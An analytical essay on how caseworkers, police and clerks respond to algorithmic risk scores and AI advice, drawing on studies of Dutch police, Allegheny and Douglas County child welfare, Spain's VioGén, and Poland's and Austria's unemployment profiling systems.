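*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether officials favour advice that agrees with their professional judgment. The researchers presented 124 Dutch police officers with up to three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A map showed two places where the officer could intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers knew from interviews with police which place most officers would prefer. For example, officers expect cash machine robbers to flee by highway in a fast car.

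The officers trusted the AI about 0.38 points more on a seven-point scale when it recommended the place that matched their own judgment. They still rated the other recommendations between 4.7 and 5.0 on average. Some officers also saw an explanation, for example that robbers often flee by highway, but this had no significant effect on trust.

Officers were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more, with the odds rising by about 27 percent for each extra point of trust. If behaviour changed only through trust, a difference of 0.38 points would raise the odds of following by only about 10 percent, moving an officer from a 60 percent chance of following the AI to about 62 percent.

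It is also reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with a competent judgment. In the earlier example of the caseworker looking for undeclared income, the system is right 97 percent of the time when the two agree and 69 percent of the time when they disagree.

Selten and colleagues conclude that front-line officials can correct faulty AI, but that biased officials will be hard to correct with fair AI. The second conclusion is plausible, but the first goes beyond the experiment. The crimes were invented and neither place was the right answer, so there is no way to tell whether an officer who rejected the AI's advice was correcting an error or making one. The study is also only indirect evidence about stereotypes, because the officers' prior beliefs were about escape routes rather than a person's ethnicity.

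### Agreement and influence

People can follow advice more often when it matches their views, even if it influences them no more than other advice. Suppose 60 officers out of 100 would choose the highway on their own, and advice changes the minds of one in ten of those who disagree with it. If the AI recommends the highway, 64 officers choose it, the original 60 plus four who changed their minds. If it recommends the other place, 46 choose that, the original 40 plus six who changed their minds. Advice that matches the officers' views seems much more persuasive, although both recommendations persuaded the same share of those who disagreed.

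To separate the two, a researcher needs to know what people would have chosen without the advice. Selten and colleagues did have a group that received no recommendation, but they left it out of the analysis because it could not test the hypotheses they had registered. In a simple model, the chance that an official chooses a candidate is

baseline + *b* × own preference + *a* × advice + *c* × (own preference × advice).

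Here *b* is the effect of the official's own preference and *a* is the effect of the advice. Selective adherence in the strict sense requires *c* to be positive, meaning that advice has more influence on people who already favor what it recommends.

Gaudeul and colleagues had the comparison group needed to look for this. In their conclusion, they report that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its advice matched their own preferences. But they also found that professionals' preferences affected their choices equally strongly with or without an AI. If people who preferred men had followed the advice to choose men while everyone else ignored it, preferences should have mattered more with the generic AI than without it. The results look more like the example of the 100 officers, in which preference and advice each have a separate effect.

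A newer experiment avoids the problem by recording each person's answer before the advice arrives. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

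Cadets changed their answers at almost the same rate whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 percent) or a human (6.1 percent). The adviser's described preparation had a much larger effect. Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, and the result suggests that an agency's description of a system could affect reliance more than the fact that it is a machine.

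Kahn and colleagues also compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets switched about half as often and were less likely to follow wrong advice from the AI. The researchers think military education may have helped, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent. That is barely better than guessing, so the public had good reason to take advice, even if some of it was wrong.

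### Selective adherence or a modest push?

Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm less often than they followed experts, cadets treated the two alike, and hiring and lending professionals ignored advice that would have earned them money. Blanket deference therefore describes these results poorly. Selective adherence fits better, because people clearly keep their own views when advice contradicts them. But the stricter claim, that a stereotype makes people more responsive to an algorithm, rests mainly on one borderline result that reversed among civil servants.

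The simplest explanation that fits the experiments is that advice shifts people's decisions slightly toward what it recommends, while their own preferences influence them about as much as before. This effect is more modest than either theory suggests, but human review is still not a reliable safeguard, because a discriminatory system can make officials' decisions worse and officials can remain prejudiced even when the system is fair.

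Officials may also believe a prediction but act on it in unexpected ways. In a field experiment, Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied caseworkers in public employment agencies who received predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed. The predictions were meant to shift the caseworkers' effort toward people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed their behaviour, but not in the way the designers intended. A survey that measures only whether someone accepts a recommendation would miss this, because the prediction leaves the caseworker to decide what to do.

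## What do caseworkers do with scores in real agencies?

Child-welfare staff in Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers film the meetings in which small teams of caseworkers decided which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 of these reports. Some teams, as part of a randomised trial, could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35 percent chance.

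The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They read the family's history and the new allegation, discussed the case and reached a first view, and only then opened the score. If it matched their view, they moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range useless, because they had to choose between investigating and doing nothing, and an 8 or a 12 didn't help them decide.

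Staff usually looked for faults in the model when a score contradicted their judgment. Some of their objections were sound, because the model used only past records and could not take account of an injury described in the new report. But staff also often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, when the model did not use criminal records. Teams closed some reports with scores as high as 19.

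Eiermann and colleagues found that scores changed only two of 207 decisions. In both, the team had planned to close the report. A score of 16 led one team to reconsider some unexplained cuts. A score of 20 led the other to contact colleagues who were already handling a report about the same child. The proportion slightly understates the effect of scores, because only some of the teams could see them.

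The researchers also found no statistical link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72). This is a little surprising, because caseworkers who detected the same dangers as the model would have investigated high-scoring children more often even without looking at the score. The model and the caseworkers may have been assessing different things. The sample was also small, so the estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by about 60 percent or raising them by about 80 percent. The tool was new, and the caseworkers knew they were on camera.

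### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar tool in August 2016 for staff who answer its child-abuse hotline. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which a worker makes a recommendation before running the score, and a supervisor then decides. If a child scored 18 or more for risk of removal, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor could still approve closing the report.

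Allegheny's tool changed which families staff investigated more than how many. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for its mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71 percent of such reports. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

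The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros in place of facts about a family, so the software had displayed wrong scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have planted wrong scores in real children's cases, but the fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study whether staff noticed the errors.

Staff investigated 66 percent of all reports with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those labeled by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose proper score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. When a report should have had the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

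One reason is that staff could still open the original records. If the software had missed a family's earlier contact with the agency, a worker could read about it there. Staff had also learned to do the job without a score, so they knew how to interpret those records.

It is less clear how much harm the wrong scores did. The 57 percent figure is still well above the overall rate of 45 percent, so mistaken labels may have led to some families being investigated. In a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova accounted for the type of allegation and the individual worker. They estimated that a mistaken label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. They describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases where closing a report needed a supervisor's approval.

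The same analysis found that, among reports that should have received the same score, staff investigated those scored too low more often than those scored correctly. A low score is unlikely to have caused this. The fault did not affect reports at random, and those it affected may have looked more serious in other ways. The evidence is good enough to conclude that staff did not follow the scores blindly, but not to estimate what share of errors they would catch.

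A "proper" score, meaning the one the model would have calculated without the fault, also may not be the right basis for a decision. Cheng and colleagues found that the model was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained on, but that staff were trying to achieve different outcomes. They also found that if the county had followed the model alone, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. Under the staff's actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. They acknowledge that some difference could be justified if one group of children faces greater need or danger, so a smaller gap is not automatically fairer.

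### Did access to a score help children?

The best evidence that these tools can help comes from a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?* (2025), in which some child-protection staff had access to a risk score. According to the summary in Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), access to the score made interventions more accurate and reduced hospital-reported injuries to children. It also narrowed racial and socio-economic gaps in how often the agency intervened.

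The injury result deserves particular weight because the agency doesn't control which injuries a hospital records. These models predict removal from home, which the agency partly decides, so acting on high scores can make the predictions come true. The trial is also stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start.

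Haim and Vaithianathan's own results are more modest. They studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, staff could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they found that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some families to a less intrusive form of assessment. It had no such effect on high-risk reports, and the effects faded with time. For the period before the tool was introduced, they lacked precise records of which meetings took place in the morning, so they could not fully check whether the morning and afternoon teams were already diverging. Vaithianathan works at the research centre that helped develop Douglas County's tool.

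A score could improve children's safety even if staff seldom change their minds. Both of the changed decisions in Douglas County involved reports that the team would otherwise have closed. The larger trial there, which Eiermann and colleagues cite, also found that staff with scores were slightly more likely to investigate reports about high-risk children. If a few such decisions prevent serious injuries, the tool may be worth having even though staff usually set it aside. But some families go through investigations that find nothing, and a count of injuries does not include the harm to them.

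### Police ratings in Spain

Spanish police seem to follow their system much more closely. VioGén, which the interior ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a man will attack the same woman again. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes how it works. Police interview the woman and record answers to 35 questions, including how severe the abuse is, whether the man has access to weapons and whether she plans to leave him. The software then gives a risk level, which guides how much protection the police provide. A woman at "medium" risk should hear from an officer again within 30 days, and one at "high" risk within a week. A woman at "extreme" risk gets protection around the clock.

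Police can overrule the rating but accept it about 95 percent of the time, officials told the New York Times in an investigation that The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since the BBC attributes it to a 2014 study. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) instead attributes it to Eticas, an algorithm-auditing organisation that had only limited data. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers about how officers use the tool.

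About 8 percent of women rated "negligible" risk and 14 percent of those rated "low" risk later reported further harm, according to interior ministry figures in The Star. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings and found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

How to interpret the second finding depends on how many women received the lowest ratings. Suppose 80 percent of all women in the system did. Since that group accounted for 56 percent of the deaths, a woman with a higher rating would have been about three times as likely to be killed. The ratings would then be informative, even though most of the deaths were among women with the lowest ones. Protection, if it works, also makes high ratings look less accurate than they were, because it prevents deaths among the women who received them.

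Killings are also very rare among the women in the system. By mid-2024, at least 247 women had been killed after an assessment. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current police procedure, reports that VioGén has been used to assist more than 831,500 women. These figures give a rate of about 3 deaths per 10,000 women. As with rare fraud, a questionnaire that identified most of the victims would therefore also produce a great many false positives.

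The label "negligible" is harder to defend. Somebody chose which scores would get it, and about a one-in-twelve chance of reporting further harm is not negligible by any ordinary standard. This technical framing had a direct practical effect, since it gave officers reassurance that the ministry's own figures did not support.

The BBC reports that Lina, a woman in Benalmádena, went to the police in January 2025 because her ex-partner was threatening her. VioGén put her at medium risk, and a court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her ex-partner. The 30-day deadline for contacting her again had not passed. A high rating would have required contact within a week, but nobody can say whether that would have saved her. The BBC's account does not establish whether an officer considered raising the rating.

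Spain has since changed the system, introducing VioGén-2 in October 2024 and a new police protocol in July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The protocol abolishes the lowest risk level, "negligible", and leaves low, medium, high and extreme, as the trade union CCOO explains in its summary. It also provides for alerts to judges and prosecutors about cases that could become lethal, and for special procedures when a man has abused several women or when police have serious difficulty protecting a victim. Whether dropping the misleading "negligible" label makes women safer depends on whether those who would once have received it now get more protection.

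Outsiders will find that hard to check. In 2018 Eticas offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free, but the ministry did not take up the offer. Eticas then made its own assessment from interviews and public records. Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of research on gender violence, dismissed it because Eticas had not used VioGén data. That criticism is fair, but the ministry controlled the data. López-Ossorio also says that the chance of further violence falls substantially once a woman reports a man and has police protection. This may well be true, but it is evidence that reporting and protection work, and an officer could still be wrong to accept a particular rating.

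### What an override rate can and can't tell us

Agreement alone does not prove automation bias, and a simple formula shows how little a 95 percent acceptance rate can establish. Suppose officers' own judgment matches the rating in a share *q* of cases, and they give way to the rating in a share *d* of the others. Then

share of ratings accepted = *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Very different police forces could produce the same result.

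| Own judgment matches the rating | Gives way when it doesn't | Ratings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 75% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |

Officers in the top row never defer to the system. Those in the bottom row disagree with it half the time, but drop their own view in nine out of ten of those cases. Both groups have an override rate of 5 percent, so the rate alone doesn't show which officers defer. The officers in the bottom row might still be acting sensibly if the ratings are much more accurate than their own judgment. The formula also assumes that officers form a judgment, but one who enters the answers and moves on to the next case may not.

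Some disagreement also never appears in the records. Early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that Polish clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results from the formula for profiling unemployed people. But *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly, so they worked around it instead. For example, a clerk could record an ambiguous answer in the way that leads to the category they think is right. The records would then show agreement, although the clerk had made the decision. The same could happen in Spain, where officers also enter the answers that determine a rating.

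A high override rate doesn't prove good judgment either. The teams in Douglas County sometimes set scores aside for mistaken reasons, such as the supposed influence of a criminal record. In Allegheny, the hotline worker makes a recommendation before running the score, which makes it easier to tell useful independence from stubbornness. Known errors, like those caused by the county's database fault, are also more informative than an overall override rate, because they show whether staff disagree with the scores that are wrong.

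### Why some offices defer more than others

Police in Málaga and caseworkers in Colorado presumably have much the same mental limitations, so those alone can't explain why the police seem to accept nearly every rating while the caseworkers rarely change their minds. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research has paid too little attention to the setting in which officials work. Drawing on the Polish case, it identifies four groups of factors that affect whether front-line staff can oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The agencies described here differ in all four, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't establish which matters most.

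Policy determines what happens after the software produces a result. In Spain, each risk level comes with compulsory protective measures, so an officer who changes a rating also changes what the police must do. Douglas County told its caseworkers that a score did not require any particular action. According to AlgorithmWatch, Poland's government intended its software to advise staff, who had the final say, but it also wanted offices to make decisions in a more standard way. A clerk who often overrode the results would have worked against that standardization.

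Workload, supervision and the risk of blame differ between agencies. Teams in Douglas County had time to argue about a case and reached decisions together. The head of the police unit in Málaga told the BBC that its officers deal with about ten new reports of gender violence a day. Polish clerks had little time to consider each result and feared trouble with their supervisors if they overrode one and the decision turned out badly.

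Staff can also be swayed by how much work it takes to justify a decision. Those using a UK Home Office tool for immigration cases reportedly have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. An explanation may be useful because a manager can check it, but requiring it for only one choice gives a tired official a reason to prefer the other. Under Allegheny's rule for mandatory labels, workers similarly needed a supervisor's approval to close a labelled report but not to investigate it. Staff and supervisors still closed about a third of the labelled reports, so such an obstacle does not necessarily lead to automatic acceptance.

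Blame can make deference rational from the official's point of view. Suppose a wrongful override would cost an official an amount *L*<sub>o</sub> in criticism or career damage, and wrongly accepting the output would cost *L*<sub>a</sub>. An official who cares only about blame should override when

P(output is wrong) > *L*<sub>o</sub> / (*L*<sub>o</sub> + *L*<sub>a</sub>).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the official should override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful override is five times as bad as wrongly following the output, the official should wait until the output is at least 83 percent likely to be wrong. When that likelihood is between 50 and 83 percent, the official would follow the recommendation while believing it to be mistaken. Training in how algorithms fail would do little to change this decision because the official already doubts the output,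 though an observer might call it automation bias.

In child protection, a high score is also harder to ignore than a low one, because the worst mistake for an agency is usually to leave a child in danger. One team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". An official who thinks a score is too low has an incentive to override it, since investigating is the safer choice. This may partly explain why Allegheny's staff were so good at catching scores that were too low.

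Skilled staff can weigh a score against their own professional judgment. Allegheny's hotline workers had years of practice without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. This will matter more as experienced staff leave, and turnover in American child welfare is high. Training in the tool itself may matter less than experience of the work. Douglas County's staff had only three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not understand what the scores meant. They still held to their own judgments, helped by an established procedure for discussing each case.

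The technology affects both what staff see and when they see it. Douglas County's screen showed the score beside a chart of the actual chances of removal, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. They had to decide for themselves what to do about a 12 out of 20, whereas a Spanish officer who sees "medium" already has a timetable for the next contact. In both American counties, staff formed a view before they saw the score. People who have just defended a decision to their colleagues may be reluctant to change it, which protects them against an inaccurate score but also makes an accurate one less useful.

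Showing staff more information would not necessarily help. Allegheny's tool displayed neither the reasons for its scores nor the facts behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying those facts might have exposed the fault. But staff might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records that allowed them to correct the errors.

Language models make that second possibility more important. Eiermann and colleagues ask how staff will respond to newer tools that can analyse written descriptions of an allegation. In Douglas County, the most reliable reason to doubt a score was that the model had not processed the new report. Staff could not make that objection to a language model that had processed everything in the file. If they also relied on its summary instead of reading the file, they would be much less likely to notice what it had left out.

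A flawed recommendation may mislead caseworkers even when they have the full file. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had the complete written cases, but flawed ChatGPT recommendations still lowered their scores. Caseworkers who know a family and can telephone a school might do better, but they might do worse at the end of a day with thirty files, when they have time to read only the summary.

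## How does a policy choice become a technical output?

Money was short when Poland's labour ministry designed the formula whose results clerks seldom overruled. When work began in 2012, the country had more than two million registered unemployed. The year before, fewer than 13 percent had received training, a subsidised job or any other active help. The law gave priority to people at particular risk, such as the young, the old and the long-term unemployed. But about 90 percent of the unemployed fell into one of these groups, so in practice local employment office staff chose whom to help.

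More money was politically hard to get, and the ministry could not simply instruct the offices, which had belonged to local government since 2000. But it controlled the development of their software. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses internal documents and interviews with 12 participants to trace how the ministry turned a rationing problem into a formula.

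### Twenty-four questions

From 2014 to 2019, everyone who wanted to count as unemployed had to go through profiling. The software needed answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, including age, sex and education, came from existing records. A clerk filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from a fixed list that the unemployed person did not see.

Each answer, or combination of answers, scored from 0 to 8 points, and more points meant that the person was supposedly less employable. The software added the points into two sums. One, *D*, stood for "distance from the labour market" and covered circumstances such as age and place of residence. The other, *R*, stood for "readiness to enter or return to the labour market" and covered attitudes and behaviour, with a higher sum meaning less readiness. The software multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.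 If *a* and *b* are the coefficients, the rule has the form

score = *aD* + *bR*.

People with low scores went into profile I and mostly got help finding vacancies. Those in the middle went into profile II, which gave access to training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs, with penalties for anyone who didn't cooperate. People with high scores went into profile III, which excluded them from all the regular programmes. They could use only outsourced services and two optional programmes, and few offices offered these. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that 40 of 104 randomly chosen offices had launched neither optional programme. Profile III's one advantage was that its members kept their free health insurance without having to look for work.

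The points show what the designers thought a good unemployed person was like. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that people scored 4 points if they had registered mainly to get health insurance, to which the law entitled them. Anyone who said the office should find them a job scored 7. Being a woman added one point. When the clerk asked what people would do to improve their chances, acceptable answers included working without a contract, although Polish labour law required a written one.

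The two researchers also give cut-offs for a plain total of the points, which is the same as setting both coefficients to 1. A person with more than 22 of the possible 155 points falls into profile II, and one with more than 59 falls into profile III. As a hypothetical example, a woman of 52 lives in a remote village and has been out of work for over two years. The example assumes that the first six answers below count towards distance, that the others listed count towards readiness, and that her unlisted answers score nothing.

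| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Is a woman | 1 |
| Is 50 or over | 5 |
| Has lower-secondary education or less | 8 |
| Speaks no foreign language | 7 |
| Has been out of work for 24 months or more | 6 |
| Lives far from the labour market | 5 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | 4 |
| Would not have registered if insured elsewhere | 4 |
| Thinks the office should find her work | 7 |
| Wrote no CV or cover letter in the past month | 4 |
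| Would accept the minimum wage only on certain conditions | 1 |
| Wants a job to support her family | 1 |
| Total | 53 |

Her distance is 32 and her readiness 21, so she scores 53 and belongs in profile II. If the ministry lowered the upper cut-off from 59 to 50, she would move to profile III and lose access to training and subsidised jobs. The ministry could get the same result by keeping the cut-off at 59 and raising the coefficient for readiness to 1.5, which would give her 63.5 points. In either case her circumstances would be unchanged, and her clerk would see only that the computer now recommended a different profile.

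### A target for each profile

The ministry set its boundaries to reach a planned result. In an internal report from 2013, it wrote that the shares of the three profiles should be as close as possible to 20, 60 and 20 percent, citing "practical, economic and strategic considerations". Its team then tried different versions of the formula on pilot data until they got roughly that division. As with the "high risk" tenth in Rotterdam, the planned size of profile III does not show how many people were beyond the help of an employment office.

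The statute, by contrast, required offices to give each unemployed person the range of help appropriate to their needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors for the offices to consider, but did not weight them or set cut-offs between the profiles. Polish courts later took this to mean that offices should judge each case individually. Parliament had not approved a target for the size of the groups and did not know that one existed.

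The ministry wrote most of the formula before these laws existed, so it could not have derived the formula from them. A version with questions and points existed by January 2013. The team calibrated it to the 20–60–20 split that December, shortly before the ministry published a draft of the regulation, and parliament passed the statute in March 2014. One participant told the researchers that the team had worked "a bit in the dark" because the draft law was secret. In 2015, after the legislation was in force, the ministry changed the formula again to produce a 15–70–15 split. It estimated that this would affect the categories of more than 10 percent of the unemployed, hundreds of thousands of people, but did not consult parliament or the public.

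Rationing is not wrong in itself. If an office can afford to train only one person in eight, it has to turn most people away, and spending the money on those in the middle may do the most good. Parliament could have written that policy into the statute and defended it. The technical framing was to tell people in profile III that their measured "employment potential" had put them there, when the ministry had already decided roughly how many people that profile should contain.

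### Measuring something

The ministry defended the tool as scientific. Its main evidence was Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test are consistent with one another. For a scale with *k* questions,

α = [*k* / (*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the variances of the questions) / (variance of the total score)].

Alpha is high when people who score many points on one question tend to score many on the others. Psychologists usually want a value above 0.7, but the ministry accepted 0.6. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are algorithms misleading?"), found that the ministry had repeatedly changed the points for individual answers to raise alpha. Alpha for the readiness scale rose from 0.395 in the pilot to more than 0.7, but the distance scale had not reached 0.6 by December 2014.

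The formula for alpha doesn't take into account whether anyone found a job. Changing the points to raise alpha could therefore make the scale more consistent without making it better at identifying who needed help. This may explain why speaking no foreign language earned 7 points, while being out of work for between one and two years, a well-known obstacle to finding a job, earned only 2. Alpha also suits tests of hidden traits, such as mathematical ability, that cause people to answer questions in a certain way. Applying it to the distance scale implied that a hidden "distance from the labour market" caused people to be 52 years old or to live in a village.

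Unlike Poland, most countries that profile the unemployed try to predict how long people will be out of work, so the predictions can be compared with what happens. Poland did not test its tool this way. The ministry cited, among other evidence that the tool worked, the lack of mass opposition from employment office staff, who had changed only 0.58 percent of the profiles. The same documents show the ministry knew that staff avoided making changes.

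This reasoning was circular, because staff had good reasons to accept a profile even when they thought it was wrong. They had to write a justification only if they departed from the recommendation. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that the software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The ministry later added a list of standard justifications to encourage corrections, but the correction rate stayed below 4 percent over the life of the system. In a 2019 survey covering 190 offices, a third of staff said they usually or always left a profile unchanged when it seemed wrong to them.

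Individuals who deferred to the formula helped sustain the ministry's technical framing. The ministry made it awkward to disagree, then took the lack of disagreement as a sign that the formula was accurate.

### How the split turned out

The formula did not produce the division the ministry wanted. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas gives shares of 2, 65 and 33 percent. The year-end figures for 2015 to 2019 were similar.

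| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Later target | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Actual, 2015–2019 | about 2% | 63–68% | 29–35% |

The middle group was close to its target size, but profile III was about twice as large as planned and profile I was almost empty. The ministry had fitted the formula to data from the pilot and the first months of use, so the planned split would have held only if later answers had resembled the earlier ones. Part of the gap may also come from counting everyone on the register on 31 December. People who find work quickly leave the register, while those who get no help tend to stay, so profile III would grow over time even if the software put only 15 percent of new arrivals in it.

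The result weakens any claim that the ministry controlled exactly who got what. But it does not make the profiles a better measure of need, since the ministry still set their boundaries to suit a budget. It also means the tool excluded more people from the regular programmes than its designers had intended, roughly 300,000 to 400,000 a year.

### A "technical act" in court

The ministry refused to publish the points, arguing that the unemployed would use them to cheat. When the Panoptykon Foundation asked for them in 2015, the ministry replied that they were not public information. The foundation sued, and in *II SAB/Wa 1012/15* (2016) the Warsaw administrative court (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie) ordered the minister to deal with the request within 14 days. The foundation then obtained the scoring rules and published them.

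The ministry had some reason to worry about cheating. AlgorithmWatch reports that the publication helped people understand the system but also helped some game it. That risk could justify keeping the points for particular answers secret, but it is a poor reason for hiding the 20–60–20 target, which would not have told anyone what to say in an interview.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner asked the Constitutional Tribunal to strike the system down, partly because the unemployed had no proper way to appeal against a profile. The speaker of parliament and the Prosecutor General both replied that the constitution did not require a separate appeal, because assigning a profile was a technical act that did not finally settle anyone's rights. They were using the word "technical" to argue against giving people a remedy, as well as to describe the system. They had a legal point, because a profile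 did not itself award or refuse a place on a course. But the Commissioner pointed out that it could shut a person out of a course that the office was offering.

In a unanimous ruling in June 2018, the Tribunal held that the law could omit a separate appeal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). It struck down the provision that let the minister decide by regulation how to assign profiles, because rules on the use of personal data belonged in a statute, but kept the provision in force for another 12 months. The Tribunal also observed that the questionnaire had modified the factors in the regulation by making them more specific.

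The government abolished profiling in 2019, so the challenge succeeded in practice. But it succeeded mainly because the wrong body had made the rules about data. Parliament could have fixed that by copying the 15 factors into the statute, and the ministry could then have kept adjusting the cut-offs as before.

### The Austrian model and the reality defence

Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed a model that avoided some of the Polish mistakes. It used past records to estimate a person's chance of finding work, so others could check its accuracy. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues examined it in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020). People with more than a 66 percent chance of working for at least 90 days in the next seven months went into the top group. Those with less than a 25 percent chance of working for at least 180 days in the next two years went into the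 bottom group. The AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive programmes on everyone in between.

In the version of the model that the AMS published, being a woman reduced the estimated odds of finding work by about 13 percent. Caring for children or relatives reduced them by another 14 percent, but only for women. A man with a 67 percent chance of finding work would be in the top group, while an otherwise identical woman would be in the middle group, with a chance of about 64 percent, or 60 percent if she had caring duties.

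Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended the model as a description of reality. Women did have worse chances in the labour market, and leaving sex out of the model would not have changed that. This is a reasonable defence of a forecast. In the example, the lower score would help the woman, because the middle group was to receive the most support. But the same reduction could hurt a woman near the lower boundary of that group by moving her out of it.

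An agency still has to decide what to do with an accurate forecast. The AMS could have given people with low scores more help, but it chose to give the bottom group cheaper support because it believed expensive courses would do little for them. That may be true, but the model estimated only people's chances of finding work without a course, not how much a course would help them. The boundaries between groups were also choices. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* notes that policymakers using such models could set the cut-off for high risk at 50, 60 or 80 percent.

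In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using its scoring system, beginning in January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition in December 2020. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back, because the lower court had not properly settled how much the score would determine counsellors' decisions. A legal challenge to a score can therefore depend on evidence about automation bias, even when the objection is to the policy built into the score.

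### Removing an answer from the menu

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a simpler change to its Risk Classification Assessment, which helps officers decide whether to hold people while their deportation cases proceed. The software rates the risk that a person will abscond or harm the public, and it used to recommend either detention or release. In 2018, Reuters reported that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017 to conform to the Trump administration's policy. An ICE spokesman said officers could still override the tool.

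This did not require changing the ratings of danger. An officer could review someone the software rated low risk on both counts and still never see a recommendation to release them. According to New York-area figures obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, ICE released about 47 percent of people it considered low risk between 2013 and mid-2017, and about 3 percent over the following two years. The new policy would probably have reduced releases even if the software had stayed the same, so the software change probably does not account for the whole drop.

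Override rates would not reveal this change. An officer who agreed with every recommendation would have released some people before 2017 and nobody afterwards, with an override rate of zero in both periods. Training officers to resist automation bias would not address the main problem either, which was that somebody senior had decided what the tool could recommend.

### From a goal to a variable

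Many such choices come before anyone writes a formula. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, a 2019 study of this stage, Passi and Barocas spent six months observing a corporate data science team. One of the team's projects was for a company that passed on potential customers to car dealers. The company wanted better customers, which is not something a model can predict. The team considered several substitutes before settling on predicting whether a person's credit score was above or below a certain level. Each substitute would have favoured different people, but the team chose mainly according to what data it had and what seemed feasible, and seldom discussed the choice in moral terms.

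The Polish ministry's team similarly replaced "needs", the word in the statute, with "employment potential", then divided this into distance and readiness and represented each with a set of questions. A person with severe health problems and no qualifications might have the greatest need for help and the lowest employment potential. The system could therefore offer people less help because their need was great, even if the clerk was careful.

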